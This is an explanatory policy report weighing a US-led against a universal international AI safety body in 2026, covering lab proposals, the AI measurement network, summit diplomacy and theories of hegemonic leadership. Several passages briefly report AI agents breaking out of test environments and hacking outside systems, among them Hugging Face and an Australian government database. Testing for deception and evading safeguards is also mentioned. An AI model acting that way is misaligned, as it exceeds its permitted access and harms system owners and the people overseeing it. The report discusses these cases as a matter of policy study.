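# Should an international AI safety body be led by the United States or open to every state?

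## What the choice is, and where AI diplomacy stands

An international AI safety body is a proposed organisation through which governments would set and apply common rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few laboratories, most of them American or Chinese, make those models. Governments already meet at AI summits and compare ways of testing models, but no worldwide organisation can inspect a laboratory or halt a model's training. Calls for such an organisation multiplied in 2026. That year OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American laboratories, disclosed that models being tested for hacking skill had broken into outside computer systems, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*.

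Those who want such a body disagree about who should found and run it. In May OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, backed a body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). This would be leadership by a hegemon, a state strong enough to set up international rules, bear much of their cost and get others to follow them. China has started its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which began in Shanghai in July with 29 member states, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The American government is itself wary. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser,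 telling the UN Security Council in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### What the body would do

The literature review *International AI Institutions*, on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, collects forty-nine proposals for new institutions and sorts them into seven models, including scientific panels, joint research, enforcing restrictions and sharing benefits. A body concerned only with frontier AI safety would have five tasks: setting standards, testing models, collecting incident reports, checking agreed limits and responding to breaches. Some of these tasks require states to reveal or give up much more than others, and much of the disagreement over leadership comes from the more demanding ones.

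Setting standards requires the least from governments, which can sign up to a standard without opening a laboratory. A standard would tell a developer what precautions to take once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Several companies already publish safety frameworks, documents committing them to such precautions, but in 2024 there was little agreement on what a framework had to contain. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed that public institutes work out a common answer. In September 2026 OpenAI went further and asked Washington to lead work on standards that also cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems enhance their own abilities without human help, according to *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (The News International, 2026).

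Evaluators need access to a model before its public release to test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. In the United States this access is voluntary. According to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, an executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers give the federal government up to 30 days with a model before release and disclaims any power to license it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American AI safety institute, has testing agreements with five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An international tester would need similar access from companies that answer to other governments. Adan and colleagues warned that companies may refuse voluntary tests if the results are shared widely, and that governments may withhold any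 result that touches national security, where the worst risks lie.

Incident reports matter because an AI failure in one country can do damage in another. In July 2026 a swarm of autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. The Center on International Cooperation describes both cases. A common body could define what counts as an incident, set who must report it and how fast, and pass on the warning. A reporting channel can also involve just two governments. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing channel between the United States and China, with regular meetings and a narrow remit.

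Checking limits is far more demanding. A limit might cap the compute (processing power and the chips that supply it) that a developer may use to train a model, or require every laboratory to slow down together. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked Washington to create international tools for deliberately slowing development. Such tools need inspectors or instruments that rival governments accept. The usual precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses inspections and accounting, known as safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

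Finally, a body needs a way to respond when a state or company breaks the rules. It can publish the finding, withdraw a benefit, call for trade restrictions or refer the matter to the Security Council. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed a forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The penalty would be exclusion. Such a body is a club, meaning that it chooses its members and can keep its benefits from outsiders. The penalty works only if the club controls something that outsiders want and cannot make for themselves, which is doubtful in China's case.

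Many governments care more about sharing AI's benefits, which is not among these five tasks. Tanner and colleagues note that in the consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The IAEA combines the two aims by both promoting and policing civilian nuclear energy. *International AI Institutions* treats a similar double mandate for AI as an open design question.

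### Who joins, who decides, who pays

A founding agreement would settle separately which states may join, who makes the decisions, and who pays for the body and enforces its rules. The labels "hegemon-led" and "universal" don't separate these matters. Any state may join a universal body without a test of its values, alliances or abilities, so "universal" describes admission. A US-led body is one that the United States founds and in which it has the deciding say over rules or admission, whoever else belongs, so "US-led" mostly describes who makes the decisions. One body can be both, and Lehane's proposal, in which the United States leads and China is a member, leans that way.

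Past organisations have combined the answers quite freely:

| Body | Who may join | Who decides | Who pays and enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM, the Western committee on strategic exports to communist states (1949–1994) | The United States and invited allies | All members, by unanimity | Each member, through its own export licences |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Any state that accepts its terms | Members, with votes weighted by financial share | Members pay by share; the Fund attaches conditions to loans |
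| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Any state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention | Members, with one vote each | Members pay on a scale like the UN's; the body has its own inspectors |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Any state | Members by consensus, or failing that by a two-thirds vote with majorities among both richer and poorer states | Richer members finance poorer ones; members restrict trade with non-members |

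COCOM was the most American of the four in spirit, but every member had a veto, and the United States' influence came from its power outside the committee. The IMF is open to nearly every state, and the United States holds about a sixth of the votes, just enough to block decisions that require an 85 per cent majority. How widely a body opens its membership therefore does not determine whether a dominant state controls it.

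*International AI Institutions* adds that small groups such as the G7 can often set policy faster because their members already agree on much. It leaves open whether an AI body should vote by consensus or simple majority, and whether an informal club would be enough to start with.

Even an AI safety body with one vote per state would probably have to rely on American companies and American export law to enforce its decisions. Tanner and colleagues report that, according to the UN's scientific panel on AI, the United States accounts for roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China for about 15 per cent. Washington also restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, a standing dispute between the two governments that Ng (2026) describes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Equal votes would still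 matter because they would decide which rules the United States was expected to enforce, though it might not enforce them.

### Five tests

AI diplomacy is too young to show which arrangement works, so the evidence has to come from earlier regimes, meaning the rules, bodies and habits by which states manage one subject, such as nuclear material or money laundering. This report compares those regimes using five tests.

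Compliance is the degree to which members do what the rules require. High compliance can mislead, because rules that require very little are easy to follow. Legitimacy is the belief, among states and publics, that a body has the right to make and apply its rules. Governments show it by accepting decisions that go against them and by not setting up competing bodies. Durability is a body's ability to keep working when power, governments or interests change. Participation by rivals means that a rival power joins and takes a real part. A rival power is a state that can build frontier AI and competes with the leading state, here chiefly China. Verification is checking, by inspection or technical means, whether a state keeps its commitments.

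A design that does well on one criterion may do badly on another. A body limited to close allies can share sensitive test results, which should help it apply its rules, but outsiders have little reason to regard those rules as theirs. Admitting a rival extends the reach of the rules but makes members more careful about what they share.

Participation and verification matter especially for frontier AI because two rivals, the United States and China, hold about nine tenths of the computing power counted by the UN panel. A body without China would leave the second-largest concentration of compute outside its rules, and a body without the United States would leave out most of the industry. Models can also spread across borders. Axios reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with open weights, reached frontier-level performance in the summer of 2026. Open weights allow anyone to download, modify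 and run a model. A safety rule that binds only American developers would not restrict such a model, even when it runs on a server in the United States.

The rivalry between the United States and China makes verification necessary. If one state slows its laboratories because of a promise that turns out to be false, it gives the other a lead, and neither government is inclined to take the other at its word. After the presidents met in May, Semafor reported that even some Americans who see value in an AI channel with Beijing are wary of trusting China. The two governments are therefore unlikely to agree to a limit that nobody can check.

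This argument applies most strongly to limits and much less to standards and testing. Three quarters of the counted compute is under American jurisdiction, so strict rules for American laboratories alone would cover a great deal of the danger, including a laboratory losing control of its own agents. Whether states take part also depends on how the body makes decisions. Lim (2026) argues in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal seat where others set the standards. If so, an offer of membership without a say in the rules will not bring China in.

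### The network of AI safety institutes

The closest thing to a working international body for testing AI is a network of AI safety institutes, the national public bodies that test advanced models. Governments agreed to create it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, without the word "safety", and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the name change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

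The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, and Germany takes part only through the EU. Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create a national institute, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026).

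Its work is technical. Members met in Seoul again in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed their first guidance on best practice. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the guidance, which is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. It covers defining a test's purpose, choosing suitable benchmarks, keeping results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability so that the test does not understate it, keeping logs and tracking down faults. Individual members have taken up narrower problems. The Canadian institute argued for openness about methods, with exceptions for material that could help an attacker, such as chemical, biological or cyber test data. AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, are next on the agenda.

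Of the five tasks, the network contributes to standards and testing but has no part in checking limits or punishing breaches. In 2024 Adan and colleagues found that it had no formal procedure for admitting members or taking decisions, and they thought it closer to a gathering than to an organisation. They proposed dividing participants into core members with votes, associates who join working groups without voting, and observers. They suggested that individual Chinese experts, university centres and technical organisations might enter as associates or observers, since the United States and its allies might be reluctant to admit the Chinese government. They thought rivals could share some material at little risk, such as definitions of an incident or advice on which models to test, but that sharing methods for drawing dangerous abilities out of a model could help a competitor build a stronger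 one.

### The events of 2026

The Center on International Cooperation observed that during the UN's high-level week in September, AI governance was moving on three scales at once: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow arrangement between Washington and Beijing, and the UN's universal processes. The year's main events fall on all three. Tanner and colleagues chronicled the June and July summits, and Axios covered a series of proposals that the AI laboratories made in July.

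- 13 May: OpenAI backs a US-led body with China as a member.
- 13–15 May: Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, meeting in Beijing, agree to open a government dialogue on AI, as told in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.
- 17 June: AI executives and G7 leaders discuss a standards forum that the United States might head, the subject of Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).
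- 25–26 June: At a Washington summit of Pax Silica, the US-led partnership on chip and AI supply chains, the United States and 34 other nations sign a statement on AI.
- 1 July: Altman sets out his US-led forum in the *Financial Times*.
- 6–7 July: The UN holds its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, open to all 193 member states.
- 14 July: Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposes an American standards body to test models before release.
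- 16 July: WAICO begins in Shanghai with 29 members. It has 38 by 19 August, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.
- 28 July: Laboratory employees publish "Pacing the Frontier".
- 21 September: OpenAI asks the United States to lead work on global technical standards.
- 23 September: The Security Council holds its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.
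- 25 September: Trump and Xi, in Washington, agree on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for incidents; ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts.
- 19 November: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year.

Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI that always stays under human control. It mentioned no new agreement on AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a deal on guardrails. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology.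 The BigGo report is weak evidence of a deal, because BigGo is a market-news site and the Chinese account doesn't mention one.

As of early December 2026, the two presidents are likely to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami that month, and the UN's Global Dialogue is scheduled to hold its second session in New York in May 2027. Ng notes that the trade truce between Washington and Beijing runs only until 10 January.

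## The case for a body led by the United States

Most of the leading laboratories and most of the world's AI compute are under American law, so the United States could impose safety rules on much of the industry without waiting for a treaty. Other governments want American models and chips, and the United States could offer these to states that adopt the same rules. Supporters also expect American leadership to be faster than a worldwide negotiation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI can change beyond recognition in the several years that Congress may need to pass a law.

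### The proposals of 2026

Between May and September 2026, the leaders of three rival companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all called for an international arrangement led by the United States. OpenAI's Sam Altman already held a similar view in 2024, when he wanted a "U.S.-led global coalition" to make a democratic vision of AI prevail over an authoritarian one, according to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024).

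Lehane's proposal of 13 May, by contrast, would give China a place. He told reporters that AI goes beyond ordinary trade disputes and that the United States could use its technical lead to build something global. His model was the IAEA, which includes China. He suggested starting by connecting CAISI with other countries' AI safety institutes, Bloomberg Law reported.

Amodei's coalition would choose members on political grounds, beginning with democracies and gradually admitting states that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards. Members would share chips and chip-making machines and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, reject AI-powered repression at home and help defend each other, which makes the coalition closer to an alliance with a safety policy than to a safety body. Amodei hopes that the whole world will eventually join, but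 he argues that the coalition is worth building even if it does not, because it would leave democracies best placed to contain repressive regimes. That is a reasonable aim for an alliance, but a permanent split would leave a rival building frontier AI outside the safety rules.

Amodei and Hassabis proposed a US-led coalition to the G7 leaders at a closed lunch in Évian on 17 June, according to CNBC's anonymous sources, cited in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). Altman described an international forum at the same lunch. Lehane said afterwards that the forum would let "the different democratic countries" work on standards and so keep their access to frontier models, Semafor reported. An OpenAI official said that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. The G20 created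 that board after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate financial regulators. It has no legal power over its members, so it relies on recommendations and peer pressure. The lunch produced no binding commitments.

Two weeks later Altman set out his forum in the *Financial Times*. Its members would include government representatives and independent technical experts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). They would agree on standards, assess models and their risks, and share the technology with those who comply. Altman also wanted the forum to supervise the laboratories, including his own, and to guard against commercial pressure to race. He cited aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA, which began in 1957 and kept working while the United States and the Soviet Union built up their arsenals.

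Hassabis gave the most detailed plan for an institution in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled his standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, funded by the American securities industry, that polices brokers under the supervision of a federal agency. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and class any model that scored above a threshold as "Frontier-class". Developers would submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in fields such as cyberattack and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards. They would revise the tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write some that the laboratories had never seen, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the method had proved itself,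 developers could sell a model in the United States only if it passed. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis described this as a first step by one country, which he hoped would lead others to agree on how to manage the worst risks. He wanted the new body to start work within months, ideally before the end of 2026, and had already briefed the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

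On 21 September, two days before Altman was due to address the Security Council, OpenAI returned to Lehane's idea of connecting the national institutes. One heading in its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* reads "The United States should lead". The institutes would set standards together through CAISI, according to *OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks* (Curi, 2026). They would also share one scale for classifying incidents, both in testing and after release.

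| Proposal | Who may join | Who decides | What participants get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehane's body (May) | Countries around the world, including China | The United States leads | Common safety standards |
| Amodei's coalition (June) | Democracies first, then states that meet its standards | Each state for itself, in coordination with the others | Chips, chip-making machines, a share of AI's economic benefits, mutual defence |
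| Altman's forum (July) | Countries and companies that follow the rules | A US-led forum of officials, technical experts and others | Access to frontier models |
| Hassabis's standards body (July) | Any laboratory whose models reach the frontier | A mostly independent board under American federal oversight | Access to the American market, and some prestige |
| OpenAI's standards plan (September) | National AI safety institutes | The institutes, working through CAISI | Common measures of risk and of incidents |

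The proposals disagree most about membership, and OpenAI has not kept to one answer. In May, China was a possible member. In June, Lehane spoke of democratic countries, and in July Altman's offer was open to any country that followed the rules. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), published two weeks after Altman's article, calls for a global approach "built on democratic values", which would make it awkward for Beijing to join. A body that grows by stages could fit all of these positions, but a government deciding whether to join would want to know which one applies to it.

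Neither Amodei nor Hassabis describes a way for other countries to overrule the United States. Amodei's coalition has little need for one, because every nation in it keeps "full authority over its own affairs". Hassabis's board has seats for independent experts, industry, the American government and open-source developers, but none reserved for foreign governments.

### Access in return for compliance

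Most of these plans depend on a bargain between the leader and everyone else, which starts with the leader's own domestic rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says the United States must have credible standards of its own before it can lead abroad. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on published safety frameworks, incident reports or independent audits, and Lehane hopes Congress will turn what these laws share into a national standard.

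The leader then offers its models and chips only to governments and companies that accept the same standards. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* describes Altman's forum as certifying both countries and companies, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage. Each new member makes the group more useful to belong to and leaves outsiders with fewer partners. Amodei wants to use this effect to steadily increase the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out.

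A little algebra shows when a government would accept. Let V be the value to it of American models and chips, C the cost of obeying the rules, and S the value of the best substitute it could get elsewhere. Let p be the probability that access, once granted, will last. The government gains by joining if

p × V − C > S.

The leader can therefore ask for strict rules (a high C) only while its technology is much better than the alternatives and its promise of access is believable. Both conditions are in some doubt. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open models could have today's dangerous cyber abilities, and more dangerous biological and nuclear ones. Such models would raise S for everyone. S is already high for China, although access to chips may be a stronger inducement than access to models.

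In June 2026 the United States gave its allies a reason to doubt its promises of access to AI. The Trump administration, citing an unspecified national security concern, barred all non-Americans from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company had to suspend the models for every customer. American allies had broken no rule, and they could not have kept their access by following one. Axios reported that Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating the models' release with no established procedure. At the G7 summit the leaders discussed letting "trusted partners" use American models, according to *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (B.T., 2026). An ally that read the June order as a warning would trust any such promise less, and Carney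 concluded that Canada needed to "build out and diversify".

Supporters of a US-led body can also cite the same event. Hassabis called it "a bit of a wake-up call" and argued that Washington needed something sturdier than improvised orders. If the test and deadline were known, a foreign hospital or bank could predict whether it would still have the model next month. This is a good argument, but it holds only if the American government limits its own power over exports. If the United States has the deciding say in the body and keeps its export power intact, other members still depend on its goodwill.

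Hassabis's plan relies less on such promises because it works mainly by controlling access to the American market. A developer from any country would have to pass the test before releasing a model there, whether open or closed, and no foreign government would need to agree. But the test would not cover models used only outside the United States, and it would be hard to stop Americans from downloading an open-weight model that had not passed.

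The bargain also needs a penalty for members who cheat. *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, advises the G7 to accept the companies' offer only if the resulting rules are enforceable and governments and civil society help write them. It cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force's standards are formally voluntary, but a country that ignores them risks being blacklisted, which damages its access to finance.

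### Theories of leadership

Economists and political scientists were debating whether cooperation needs a dominant state long before anyone proposed an AI safety body. The modern debate began with the economic historian Charles Kindleberger, who argued in *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and so long because no country stabilised the world economy. A stabiliser would have kept its market open to goods that others could not sell, continued lending abroad during the downturn, and supplied money in a panic. Britain had done these things before 1914 but could no longer afford to, and the United States had the means but was unwilling.

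Later writers, including the political scientist Robert Keohane, who named it, developed this into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that open and stable international rules depend on one dominant state. The theory draws on the economics of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they paid. Small states each prefer to let others pay, so none of them does. But a large enough state may gain more from the good than it costs to provide, and will then pay for it even if the others contribute nothing.

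Some of an AI safety body's work would benefit every country even if only one paid for it. If testers discover that a model can help someone make a pathogen, and its developer fixes the fault, people in every country are safer. The United States has the laboratories, the testers and a great deal to lose, so it might pay for such work alone.

Duncan Snidal criticised the theory in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985). One objection was that many of the benefits a leader provides are not public goods. If a leader can exclude others from a benefit, it can charge them for it, and may then run the regime mainly for its own profit. It therefore does not follow that everyone is better off when a leader provides order. The AI proposals combine a public good, protection from a runaway model, with a private good that is easy to withhold, access to the best models and chips. The leader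 would offer that access to others in return for contributing to the protection. That could work very well, but the leader could also attach conditions unrelated to safety, such as buying its products.

Snidal also argued that a few states together can do the work of a hegemon. Suppose a testing programme costs the state that runs it 10 and gives every state benefits worth 4. No state would run one alone. If three states each run one, each receives 12 for its 10, so all three do better than with no testing, even if no other country contributes. The arrangement holds only while each of the three can see that the other two are paying. On this view, a decline in American dominance need not end cooperation, and a group containing the United States, its allies or China might be able to do without a single leader.

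A different theory supports starting with a small group, whoever leads it. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that the order in which states join affects how much they end up committing to. An organisation that begins with everyone has to settle for what its reluctant members will accept. If the most willing states begin alone and admit others later on the existing terms, the organisation can grow large and still require more of its members than if every state had joined at the start.

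For example, six states might want a testing rule of strictness 9, 8, 7, 4, 3 and 2 respectively, on a ten-point scale. Any change needs a two-thirds majority, and each state votes for changes that bring the rule closer to the level it wants.

If all six states start together with no rule, each increase needs four votes. The states that want 9, 8, 7 and 4 supply them until the rule reaches 4, where it stops. If the three strictest states start alone, two votes are enough, and they raise the rule to 8. The others then join one at a time. Only when the last one joins do four members want a rule looser than 8. They can lower it to 7 but no further, because only three members want it below 7. The same six states, voting in the same way, therefore end with a rule of 7 instead of 4.

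This is the best theoretical support for Amodei's plan to begin with aligned democracies and widen the circle, but it has two conditions. First, late joiners must want to enter on the founders' terms. The models and chips matter here because a state that would choose a rule of 2 needs a reward for living under a rule of 8. Second, the founders must be the states that want the strictest rules, so the theory supports American leadership only if the United States is one of them.

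### Washington's position

Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 that the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that people would not adopt a technology held back by bureaucracies and central control. He said safety can become an excuse for centralisation, which increases the danger that someone uses AI for "tyrannical control". He added that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

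The administration also worries about who would write the rules. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said in early June 2026 that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, but the administration had not decided how to do so, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*. At the Pax Silica summit on 25 June, he offered partnerships among free-market economies as the alternative to a global framework, IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. He said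 governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity".

The position hardened in September, when AI reached the Security Council. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that Trump used that phrase in the same week that Altman and Amodei went to the UN to ask for oversight. According to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, Kratsios told the Council that the United States rejected any attempt to build a global system for controlling superintelligence. He saw no reason to pause development, and thought that countries should make their own arrangements for understanding and using the technology. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, argues that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" put him at odds even with Xi.

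Much of this applies to a universal body but not to a US-led one. A coalition that the United States controls would not let China write the standards, and the Action Plan supports "likeminded nations working together" on AI. Amodei's principle that each state keeps its authority should also resolve Helberg's doubts about supranational bodies. The White House and the laboratories therefore differ little on membership and sovereignty, but much more on the body's purpose. Kratsios objects to making safety the centre of AI policy at all, and safety would be central to this body even under an American chairman.

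The administration's conduct has been less consistent than its speeches. Axios reported in July that officials had admitted in private that a completely hands-off policy could not last. By then the government had intervened twice in a few weeks, first over Anthropic's models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Hassabis described what he had heard from the administration about his plan as "very positive".

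### The companies' interest

Kratsios's charge that safety rules protect established companies applies directly to the people proposing a US-led body. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security staff to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Critics call this regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit its largest firms. The companies also had investors to consider, as two of the three were preparing to sell shares to the public when their chief executives went to the G7, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit*.

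Brookings, which receives donations from Google, called the executives' offer "obviously self-serving". If every country wrote its own rules, the companies could no longer sell one product to one large market, and Amodei urged the leaders at Évian to "resist the temptation to splinter". OpenAI has a similar interest at home. In its *Public policy agenda*, it says it wants a federal framework to override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's plan for federal regulation, found that the company had worked out this override in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on.

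The companies have answered the charge. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* promises to reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". Lehane wrote in September that the requirements should cover only a handful of rich laboratories, not start-ups. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier. Lehane also argued that public rules would spread power more widely, because the frontier laboratories now mostly decide for themselves how to handle frontier risks.

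The exemptions ease the burden on small firms, but a new company whose model crossed the threshold would face the full cost of testing just as it began to compete with the incumbents. They also don't help a foreign laboratory such as France's Mistral, which under Hassabis's plan would send its best model to a body overseen by the United States and funded largely by industry. Lehane's point about private rule-making is stronger. The companies are asking for limits on themselves, including common rules on when development should slow or stop, and firms that cared only about their market position would have little reason to ask for those. The companies can be right despite their interest in the plan, but that interest is a good reason to examine its vague parts closely.

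### A US-led body without American leadership

None of these proposals can go ahead as written until the United States is willing to found the body it would lead. In Kindleberger's account of the 1930s, the United States likewise had the means to lead but not the will. Hegemonic stability theory explains why a leader would be useful, but not how to persuade a country to lead.

Parts of the plan can proceed anyway. Lehane said in September that OpenAI would work with other laboratories on voluntary standards "with or without government support", and the American states can keep passing similar laws. CAISI can compare methods with its foreign counterparts through the existing network. These efforts could produce standards, tests and perhaps a common way of reporting incidents, but not the bargain, because companies and state governments do not control American export policy and cannot promise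 a foreign government lasting access to anything.

The federal government already uses the powers that the bargain requires. It restricts chip exports, it cut foreigners off from two models in June, and it is gathering partners around its supply chains through Pax Silica. None of this depends on whether a partner has adopted rules for frontier AI. A US-led safety body would add that condition, which is a much smaller change than creating new powers. This is the main reason to keep the design ready in case the White House changes its mind.

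US policy did move quickly in 2026. An administration that had resisted regulation signed an order on voluntary testing in June, and in September it agreed to talk to China regularly about AI incidents. Another serious accident might change the policy further. But the longer a plan waits for Washington, the less its offer of access will be worth, because other models are improving. If Hassabis's estimate of 18 months is right, open models could have dangerous abilities by the beginning of 2028, and governments and others that had accepted no rules could use them.

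## The case for a body open to every state

Open models with dangerous abilities would reach every country, including many that no coalition is likely to invite. Supporters of a universal body argue that letting these countries help write the safety rules would be fairer and would make the rules work better.

### Shared danger and an equal say

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, answers Amodei on behalf of the Toda Peace Institute. He accepts Amodei's domestic plan, under which governments could block a model that independent testers judge too dangerous, but rejects the international half, a coalition of democracies. A pathogen designed with a frontier model would threaten people inside and outside the coalition, as would a model that escaped human control. Poorer countries are among the most exposed because their hospitals have little spare capacity, their infrastructure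 is poorly defended against hackers, and their economies often depend on a few digital platforms. Ryan notes that Amodei's essay mentions the developing world only once, as a recipient of benefits that the coalition might choose to hand out.

Every country has an interest in AI safety, but that alone does not show that every country needs a seat. When American testers find a dangerous fault and the developer fixes it, people in Bangladesh are safer too, even if their government is not a member. The case for wider membership therefore depends on work that a closed group cannot do alone.

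Ryan thinks such a group would struggle with verification and legitimacy. Inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, including in countries that the members distrust, and governments cooperate more readily with rules they helped to shape. China is the obvious example, but smaller states also matter because they host data centres, resell chips and have servers on which anyone can run an open model. Their police would have to find a criminal group that used such a model, and their regulators would have to pass on incident reports. A government that had no part in making the rules has little reason to spend money on any of this.

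A US-led club would attract such governments with access to models and chips. A universal body would offer them a vote, which they would keep even if Washington changed its export policy. The two offers could be combined, and if a universal body offered only a vote, many governments might prefer the chips.

The argument from equal standing would hold even if a closed group could do all the work alone. At the launch of WAICO in Shanghai, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern a technology that will shape humanity's future. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the UN General Assembly in September that AI will affect every state and so needs "rules that every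 State has had the opportunity to shape". The UN Charter supports their argument, since its first principle is the sovereign equality of the UN's members.

What this argument justifies depends on what counts as a say. Mottley asks for a chance to shape the rules, which a state could have by taking part in an open negotiation, even if the resulting body weighted its votes by money, as the IMF does. One vote per state is a much stronger demand and harder to defend as fairness to people, because India, with more than 1.4 billion inhabitants, would have the same vote as Tuvalu, with about ten thousand. Amodei could add that many governments do not speak for their people. Ryan replies that a coalition which draws its authority from democracy weakens its claim to that authority when it shuts others out of writing the rules. That is a fair criticism of a closed coalition, but admitting an unelected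 government does not give its citizens any more say.

### What governments asked for at the UN

Governments outside the West disagreed about AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements by eleven governments other than China and the Western AI powers. Of these, only Türkiye asked for a new treaty. Its president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, said that a common legal framework was "long overdue" and urged states to move faster towards a UN convention on AI, which would bind the states that ratified it.

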